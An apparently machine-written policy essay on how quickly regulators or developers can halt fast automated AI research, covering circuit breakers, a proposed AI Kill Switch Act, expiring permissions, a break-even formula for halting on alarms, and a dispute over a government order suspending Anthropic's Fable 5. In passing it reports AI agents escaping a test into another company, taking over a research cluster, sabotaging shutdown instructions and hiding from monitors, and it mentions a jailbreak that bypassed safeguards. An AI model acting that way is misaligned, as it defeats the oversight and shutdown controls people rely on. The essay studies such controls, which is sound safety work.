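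The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission described the order as effective upon issuance, yet it gave the operator 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running. Most of the response time was the week between the report and the order, which immediate effect could not have shortened. At 30 times the baseline pace, that week would be equivalent to 210 days and the 36 hours to 45 days.

The order also lasted much longer than the emergency that prompted it. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the commission let the plant restart two years later. An order that takes effect at once can be brief, but its drafters have to include a time limit.

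### Stock market halts that nobody has to order

US stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall far enough in a day. These rules, known as circuit breakers, became permanent with the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% limit applies. According to the New York Stock Exchange's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the 7% and 13% limits can each stop trading only once a day.

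A circuit breaker has all three properties. The exchanges settle its terms in advance, it binds everyone at once, and nobody has to decide on the day that there is an emergency. It worked four times in March 2020, each time promptly halting trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. Staff still opened a conference call between exchanges and regulators each time before the index reached the limit, and kept it open until trading resumed.

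The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades made after the four halts had begun, and some futures kept trading for a minute. An exchange can cancel a trade by changing its records, but a developer can't undo the transfer if an automated researcher sends a file outside the company in the minute after a halt should have begun. A research halt would therefore need to let fewer actions through than a market halt.

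The exchanges needed several attempts to find a good trigger. Their first rules, from 1988, stopped trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points. They later raised this to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that the first halt, in October 1997, came after a fall of only 4.5%. The exchanges then switched to percentages, with the lowest limit at 10%. In May 2010, the market dropped 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt, and two years later the exchanges lowered that limit to 7%.

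A trigger for AI research could become outdated faster than that. Suppose a rule written in early 2025 had required a company to halt research once AI wrote half of its code. Anthropic would have reached that threshold by May 2026, months before it reported that AI had doubled its pace of progress. The threshold would have seemed alarming in early 2025, but it would have stopped research that was hardly faster than before.

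The S&P 500 is also public and changes from second to second, but a company's progress multiplier can't be observed directly. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic relied on months of benchmark scores. An automatic trigger based on the multiplier might therefore react weeks after research had sped up. Automatic triggers are better suited to events that a computer can record as they happen, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission.

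A halt can also work properly without doing much good. The commission found that the March 2020 halts operated as designed and did not appear to harm the market, but it considered the evidence inconclusive on whether they had calmed it.

### How fast the AI Kill Switch Act would be

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order an AI company to shut down a system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives records its introduction as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The text that Lieu posted, stamped ten days earlier, sets these time limits:

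| Step | Time limit | Does the order bind meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports an incident to the government | 15 days after learning of it | No order yet |
| Secretary finds that an incident has occurred and consults two other officials | None | No order yet |
| Developer carries out the order | None | Yes |
| Developer preserves the model and its records, tells users and confirms compliance | "As soon as practicable" | Yes |
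| Developer asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | Yes |
| Secretary rules on the request | 5 days | Yes |
| Developer asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order | Not specified |

Once an order arrives, the bill is about as strict as the nuclear rule. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and if the Secretary fails to rule within five days, the request counts as refused. But unlike the Mine Act, the bill doesn't prevent a court from granting temporary relief.

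The steps before the order could take much longer. If research moves at 30 times the baseline pace, the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident are equivalent to 450 days at the baseline pace. The Secretary may act sooner on information from elsewhere, but first has to find that an incident "has occurred", so a serious risk of one is not enough. The bill does mention "evidence of a credible risk", but in a passage about the graduated controls that the government should consider requiring companies to have ready.

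The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither can veto the order, but somebody has to reach them both, and the text names no deputies. If each takes two hours to answer on a Saturday night, consulting them in turn takes four hours. A developer working at 30 times the baseline pace, with a limit of seven equivalent days, has 5.6 hours for the entire shutdown.

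The text sets no deadline for the shutdown itself. The Secretary may order any action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which presumably includes setting a deadline. But officials would have to choose that deadline during the emergency, probably with little idea of how quickly the company's engineers could comply.

A separate clause in the bill could excuse a slow shutdown. A failure to comply doesn't count as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose automatic stop failed, as OpenAI's did in September, might owe nothing even if the shutdown then took days, provided it repaired the system within those 30 days.

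Companies that defy an order face fines of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The maximum fine would be ruinous for a company that barely met the bill's revenue test of $500 million a year, because each day's fine would exceed two weeks of revenue. But a company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than $20 million every day, and one with $50 billion would earn the daily fine in about three and a half hours. If the company's research were running at 30 times the baseline pace, each day of defiance would gain it a month of progress at the baseline pace. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

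### Why the bill may not reach internal research

The bill requires covered companies to be able to stop "inference" (running a trained model), so an order could in principle stop automated researchers, though it may never reach them.

A company is covered only if it offers a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that kept all its models for its own research would be exempt. The bill is less clear about a company that sells one model and keeps a better one for its own research. It defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it, which must exceed $100 million, so the better model might qualify. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes covered systems more narrowly, as those offered to third parties. The Secretary would have to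 update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could settle the question then.

The exclusion of testing is a bigger problem. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses). The intrusion at Hugging Face started in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Someone could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company, but lawyers might need more than 5.6 hours to settle the point. The September incident happened in a training run, so it is more likely to qualify.

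Boards have other reasons to halt research, and the bill covers them poorly. The incidents it lists are all things that have already gone wrong: sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitors, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. An alarming test result comes from structured testing by definition, and research that exceeds an agreed speed isn't an incident, even if it is 30 times as fast as before.

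On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants the House to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the end of this Congress on 3 January. If the House doesn't, the bill will have to wait for the next Congress, in which Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. Even if it became law on 3 January, the first rules requiring companies to have a shutdown capability wouldn't be due until early April.

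### What an order to halt research would need

People need to know who can issue the order. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a new AI system speeds up a company's research tenfold, and worried employees don't know whom in the government to contact. They recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency, and a clear division of responsibility between agencies. The person who issues the order also needs deputies, because a transatlantic flight could put that person out of reach for longer than the 5.6 hours available for the shutdown.

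*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes such an arrangement for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff could request a pause in training, and one person on duty would carry it out before management decided whether it was justified. Senior staff would take turns on duty and have no contact with the model during their shifts, in case it tried to manipulate them. Whoever requested the pause might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and a longer pause would require approval from more senior people.

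A government chain of command can also be quick if officials practise using it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. If AI research were running at 30 times the baseline pace, the time saved would be equivalent to more than ten days of research at the baseline pace. In exercises, the State Department now aims to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

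The issuer then needs a measurable trigger. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm is a good model. Triggers based on dangerous capabilities are harder to specify. Hastings-Woodhouse finds that companies' published thresholds are often vague, and recommends making staff report a capability well before it reaches the level that requires a pause. This would give people time to prepare the order.

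Someone has to map the research in advance to set the order's scope, since an inspector can't walk around it as they would a mine. The map would list each model in use, including unreleased versions, along with the machines it runs on and the people who can stop it. It would also mark any safety research that should continue. OpenAI had no complete list of this kind in July, or it would have found the last version of its model before 29 July.

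Chan and colleagues want governments, data centre operators and AI companies to develop incident procedures together, including options to pause specific research workloads. If an AI company refuses to stop its research or has lost control of its systems, the operator could stop the research instead. But an operator that can't tell one job from another may only be able to shut down the whole building.

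Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring some automated research to run on isolated networks, so that AI systems can't escape. But isolation can slow a shutdown. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a data centre cut off from outside networks can't have a remote off switch, so even the president would have to reach a designated person on the project. A shutdown would then depend more on the deputies and their telephone numbers than on any device in the White House.

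Regular tests would show whether the procedure works. When the New York Stock Exchange applied to make its circuit breakers permanent, the Securities and Exchange Commission questioned its testing plan, which did not require the exchange to take part. The exchange agreed to join every industry-wide test, and its members must report if their systems fail to process the test messages. The exchange must also help analyse every real halt within six months. An AI developer could hold similar drills by stopping a real group of research jobs without warning and recording when the last one ended.

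The issuer can also use a drill to set a realistic time limit for compliance and compare that limit with the delay budget. If the budget is 5.6 hours and the drill takes nine, the developer has to improve its procedure or slow its research before an emergency, because an order can't make its engineers work faster. The limit also has to shrink as research speeds up. Exchanges recalculate the index levels for their circuit breakers every day, and a regulator could similarly update the compliance limit each time the developer's multiplier is re-estimated.

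Suppose a developer has all of this in place. A monitor raises an alert 15 minutes after an agent breaks out, and staff spend 30 minutes trying to show that it is a false alarm. They can't, so the duty officer issues the prepared order, which reaches the engineers in ten minutes and gives them four hours to stop every job on the list. The whole response takes just under five hours, or about six equivalent days at 30 times the baseline pace. The engineers' four hours account for five of those six days, so any further reduction would have to come mainly from faster ways of stopping jobs.

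### Permission that runs out

A regulator or a board could instead permit research for a limited period, after which it must stop unless someone renews the permission. If people are undecided, asleep or out of reach when the period ends, the research stops, whereas it would continue if stopping it required a halt order.

Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar proposal for the hypothetical government project. Work on a model would stop at set points, such as before training begins or before staff use the model for research, unless the project's board voted by a supermajority to continue. The technical team would first have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe enough. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider setting conditions for continued development, including limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given time.

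These checkpoints depend on events, so a model that has passed its last one could go on doing research for months without another vote. A permission with an expiry date would close that gap, but if nobody can revoke it early, people who decide to stop just after a renewal have to wait almost the whole period. At 30 times the baseline pace, a weekly permission would allow up to 210 equivalent days of further research. If shutdown takes two hours, the permission could last only 3.6 hours to keep further research within seven equivalent days.

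Someone would have to renew a 3.6-hour permission almost seven times a day, and would probably soon do so without checking. Accidental stops would also become more common. If one renewal in a thousand fails because of illness or a computer fault, a daily permission would lapse by mistake about once every three years, and a 3.6-hour permission more than twice a year.

A better arrangement is a longer permission that the issuer can revoke at any time. The issuer can then revoke it in urgent cases, and it expires if nobody manages to decide. Weekly renewal would leave time for a real review.

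The permission could also expire after a certain amount of research. If it covered 30 days of research at the baseline pace, it would last only one day at 30 times that pace, so reviews would become more frequent as research sped up. Since the speedup is hard to measure, a regulator might instead ration computing power, which is easier to meter. But better software gets more research out of the same chips, so the ration would have to shrink over time.

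Changing the default wouldn't help if the people responsible saw nothing wrong. The OpenAI staff who advised against stopping the test on 27 June would presumably also have renewed a permission to run it, if their approval had been enough. They might have found it harder to write a safety case explaining why the agents' messages were harmless, and an independent board might have asked more questions. Much of the benefit of changing the default therefore comes from requiring evidence that continuing is safe.

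That requirement could stop research for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to produce a watertight safety case for very advanced models before they can be trained, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A regulator that adopts the rule has to be willing to let research stop even when nobody has found a specific danger. Otherwise it will start accepting weak safety cases, and getting permission will become a formality.

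The permission also has to control the machines directly. If people have to stop the research when the permission expires, they may be as slow as they would be with an order. The developer could build a check for a current permission into something that every research job needs, such as the container service that OpenAI shut down in July. Without a current permission, the service would start no new containers and close the existing ones. The check would have to run on computers that the automated researchers can't reach. Otherwise, agents with administrator access, like those that took over part of OpenAI's research cluster, might renew their own permission.

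## False alarms, misuse and how sure an authority must be

An authority that can stop research within hours, such as a regulator or the developer's own board, could also stop it for no good reason. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm, and finding out whether the danger is real will take three days. The authority can halt the research before investigating or let it continue until the investigation is over.

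Let p be the probability that the danger is real, h the harm done by each equivalent day of research if it is, and F the cost of each calendar day of a needless halt. A calendar day contains m equivalent days, so letting research run for another day has an expected cost of p · h · m. Halting for a day has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F. Halting first is therefore better when

p · h · m > (1 − p) · F,

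or, put another way, when p is above

F / (F + h · m).

If h equals F, this break-even probability is 50% at the baseline pace, about 9% at ten times that pace and about 3% at 30 times. At 30 times the baseline pace, the authority should therefore halt on an alarm that is very probably false. If every alarm had exactly the break-even probability of being real, 30 out of 31 halts would be needless, but the danger prevented by the other halt would have done as much harm as the 30 needless halts combined.

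The values of h and F may differ, and the break-even probability is sensitive to their ratio. It would be 9% even at the baseline pace if h were ten times F, and 25% at 30 times that pace if h were a tenth of F.

The length of the investigation doesn't appear in the formula because it multiplies both sides. The length does matter if stopping causes a one-off loss, such as the work of restarting interrupted experiments. Suppose this loss equals one day's F, h equals F, and research runs at 30 times the baseline pace. For a three-day investigation, the authority should halt first if p is above about 4%. For a 30-minute check, it should halt first only if p is above 62%. OpenAI's rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause, therefore makes sense even for very fast research.

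### Whether speed justifies acting on weaker evidence

So far F has been a fixed sum, which is hard to defend. A developer that works at 30 times the baseline pace and halts for a day does without 30 equivalent days of research, some of it useful. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and they want policymakers to weigh the costs of delayed progress. If each equivalent day of research is worth f, then F = f · m, and the break-even probability becomes

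f · m / (f · m + h · m) = f / (f + h).

Faster research increases the harm from an unnecessary shutdown and the harm from a delayed one by the same factor. The authority therefore needs as much evidence to order a shutdown at 30 times the baseline pace as it does at the baseline pace.

Some costs of a halt, such as salaries, stay the same when research speeds up, but this helps only a little. If F equals h at the baseline pace, and F is half fixed costs and half forgone research, the break-even probability falls from 50% at that pace to 35% at ten times the pace and 34% at 30 times, and it never drops below a third.

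A halt postpones benefits without destroying them. After a three-day halt, the developer resumes where it left off, and everything it discovers afterward arrives three days late. If the research eventually leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a day, the delay means 3,000 more deaths, whether research runs at the baseline pace or 30 times faster. F may be very large, but it doesn't grow in proportion to m, so a higher multiplier still lowers the break-even probability.

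For some benefits, the loss may be even smaller. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. If a drug must wait a year for a place in a clinical trial, three days without AI research may not delay it at all.

This answer holds only if the halt ends and research resumes at the same pace. A three-day halt that turned into a permanent ban would destroy the benefits. A developer with a close rival may also lose its lead for good, though the public could still get the treatment from the rival.

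The harder requirement is that the halt must prevent the harm, not just postpone it. If investigators miss a real danger and research resumes, the halt only delays the catastrophe by three days. If they find only half of the real dangers, the break-even probability at 30 times the baseline pace doubles to about 6%.

Speed justifies acting on weaker evidence when the harm is irreversible and an investigation has a good chance of finding its cause. Suspected sabotage of a successor model might qualify if the developer has kept complete records. General unease about the pace of research probably doesn't, because it is unclear what a three-day investigation could find.

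### Alarms that come too often

The authority has to estimate p, and an alarm is weaker evidence if false alarms are common. Suppose a real danger arises on one equivalent day in 1,000, and the monitor catches 90% of these dangers but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. About 8% of its alarms are then real, which is enough to justify halting first at 30 times the baseline pace if h equals F. If it raised false alarms on 5% of the other days, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real, and the authority should investigate first. Catching 99% of the dangers instead of 90% would barely change the share of alarms that are real.

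False alarms also become more frequent as research speeds up. At 30 times the baseline pace, one false alarm per 100 equivalent days is one every 3.3 calendar days. If each led to a three-day halt, research would be stopped almost half the time, and engineers who had already stopped for 20 false alarms might not hurry for the next one. If each halt lasted only the six hours needed to investigate, research would be stopped about 7% of the time. An authority that wants to act on weak evidence therefore needs investigators who can work quickly.

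Anthropic accepts a lot of false alarms from the automated filters on its Fable 5 model. It set the filters to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A blocked user gets an answer from an older model instead, so F is very small and the break-even rule supports blocking a request on slight suspicion. F is far larger when the whole model is withdrawn.

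### The dispute over the June directive

Anthropic did this in June to comply with the Commerce Department's order. According to a briefing on Mondaq, a legal news site, the order is the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's security team told the White House, according to reports summarized by InfoQ (2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and the model would return to general release as soon as possible.

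Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak" (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards). The company says other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and argues that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

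Anthropic's later tests support its complaint. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models that it asked to write the exploit did so. If those results are right, p was high and h was close to zero, because the jailbreak was real but gave attackers little that other models didn't already offer. The company ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, though it reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

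The government's defenders can point out that the order led Anthropic to train a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says the controls ended after the company added safeguards, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the company had agreed to security commitments. But Anthropic could probably have trained the filter with the model still in service, so withdrawing the model was useful only to the extent that it prevented attacks in the meantime.

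A progress multiplier would not have strengthened the government's case, because the order restricted access to finished models and did not stop research. Speeding up the developer's work 30 times does not speed up attackers by the same amount. Before sending the letter, officials could also have asked Anthropic to compare Fable 5 with other models. The company was ready to make that comparison publicly within hours of receiving the letter.

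Part of the problem, as Anthropic points out, is that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that scores jailbreaks on four things: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first. A similar scale for alarms about automated research would give an authority an estimate of h before it had to act.

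### Criticism of the Kill Switch Act

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act see it as the kind of legal process that was missing in June. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, Chris MacKenzie announces that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorses the bill and considers it a commonsense safeguard. The bill's critics object to it for several different reasons.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes two complaints about the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. The bill's slow steps before an order support the first complaint. A quicker procedure is the obvious remedy, but it would increase the risk of misuse because it leaves less time for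 anyone to object to a bad order.

According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer generally thinks experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. In the break-even rule, this means he wants p to be high. That position is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected later, but if research is fast and the harm is permanent, the authority may have to act before the threat is concrete.

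He also fears a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum and no longer competing to do better. That could happen, but competition hadn't guaranteed a working switch either, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, when there was no federal requirement. Requiring companies to pass unannounced shutdown drills would at least make a working switch the minimum.

Thierer's point about foreign competition is harder to answer. American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so an American company that halted for three days at 30 times the baseline pace would lose 90 equivalent days of its lead. Keeping halts short limits this loss but can't remove it. Thierer also raises the First Amendment, and *Reason* notes that a proposed "internet kill switch" failed after 2010, partly because of fears for free speech. An order that stops only internal research leaves the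 company's public model running, though a government could still threaten such an order to punish the company for what that model says.

Other critics think a kill switch would be a security risk. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994 researchers found a flaw that let outsiders exploit this access. But the bill wouldn't give the government such access, because the company would keep control of its servers and carry out the order itself, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. An attacker could still steal an engineer's credentials and use the company's own switch. If the switch stopped only research, the attack would cause a needless halt, which would be expensive but less dangerous than a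 blackout.

A switch that also stops customers' models could do more damage. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, warns of new risks to critical infrastructure. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight if someone triggers it too aggressively or without clear standards. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the risk to infrastructure when writing the rules, along with measures such as moving services to a backup system or an earlier model. Halting only research largely avoids the problem, because banks and power companies don't depend on a developer's unfinished experiments.

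Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The bill does name an official and list the incidents that count, but it leaves the Secretary to judge which measure is proportionate.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government with this kind of discretion could slow research at every company except a favoured one. A high multiplier makes this more tempting, because even a short halt then puts a company far behind its rivals, and lifting the halt doesn't restore its lead. The break-even rule offers no protection, because an official acting in bad faith can claim that p is 4%. Almost any worrying test result is enough to support a pretext when the threshold is 3%, whereas a law that requires better than even odds would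 force the official to produce substantial evidence.

The June order applied to one company, although Anthropic found that models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot could do the same things. The report that prompted the order was about Fable 5, so singling out one company isn't evidence of favouritism. But it was hard for anyone outside the government to check for favouritism, because the letter wasn't public. Anthropic wants future rules to apply equally to all frontier developers.

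### Safeguards and the delay each one adds

Some protections against error and abuse cost no time before the stop, while others could use up most of a delay budget. The times below are assumptions, converted at 30 times the baseline pace:

| Safeguard | Delay before the stop | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional halt with a fixed end | None | None |
| Review after the stop | None | None |
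| Graduated measures | None for the first, 1 hour to decide on each stronger one | 1.25 days a step |
| Second signatory, on duty | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Second signatory, off duty on a Saturday night | 2 hours | 2.5 days |
| Reasons published a day after the order | None | None |
| Reasons published before the order | 6 hours | 7.5 days |

A *provisional halt* is a short halt that the authority imposes before it has established the facts. Unless a review confirms it, the halt ends and the research can restart. Since it adds no delay, every fast order should probably start as one. Orders under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, have no expiry date, and they stand if the Secretary doesn't answer a company's request for reconsideration.

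A halt with a fixed end can expire too soon. If investigators still put p at 20% after three days, letting research resume at 30 times the baseline pace would be a mistake under the break-even rule, with h equal to F. The reviewers should be able to extend the halt, but only if the authority shows them new evidence each time. Otherwise the authority could keep a company closed for months through repeated three-day extensions. The bill would have the reviewers work for the official who issued the order, but they should be independent of that official.

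Graduated measures help only if the first one is well chosen. Slowing research to a tenth of its pace prevents nine-tenths of the harm but also gives up nine-tenths of the useful research, so it requires about as much evidence as a full halt. Cutting the automated researchers' outside connections might prevent half the harm while giving up only a tenth of the useful research. At ten times the baseline pace, with h equal to F, that would be justified if p were above 2%, compared with 9% for a full halt. The authority could cut the connections at once and use the next hour to decide on further measures.

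Requiring a second signatory adds little delay if someone is always on duty. If each of two officials independently approves a needless halt one time in ten, both will approve it only one time in 100. In practice the rate will be higher, because they will look at the same alarm and make some of the same mistakes. The second signature is probably more useful against abuse than against false alarms, provided the second official doesn't owe the job to the first. It also lets one more person block a justified halt, so the law should specify what happens if the second official can't be found.

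Publishing the reasons for an order makes it easier to see whether the authority treats companies alike. The bill requires the Secretary to report to Congress on each order, but it sets no deadline in days and doesn't require publication. An authority may have good reason to withhold details of an unfixed flaw from the public for a while, but it has much less reason to withhold them from the company that has to fix it. In June, Anthropic had to work out for itself which report the order was based on.

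Reversing an order takes time too. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. They ended when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stated in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Some US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The 18 days therefore included developing and testing a fix as well as finding out how serious the problem was.

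Suppose an authority halts research first, and investigators need three days to establish the facts, but a needless halt lasts 18 days because lifting it is so slow. Halting first still prevents only three days of harm if the danger is real. If the danger isn't real, it now costs 18 days of F. With h equal to F, the break-even probability at 30 times the baseline pace rises from 3% to

18 / (18 + 3 × 30) ≈ 17%,

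and at ten times the pace from 9% to 38%. An authority that is slow to lift its halts therefore needs much better evidence before it imposes one. It could save time by settling in advance who can lift a halt and what they must see first, and by having that person on duty as well.
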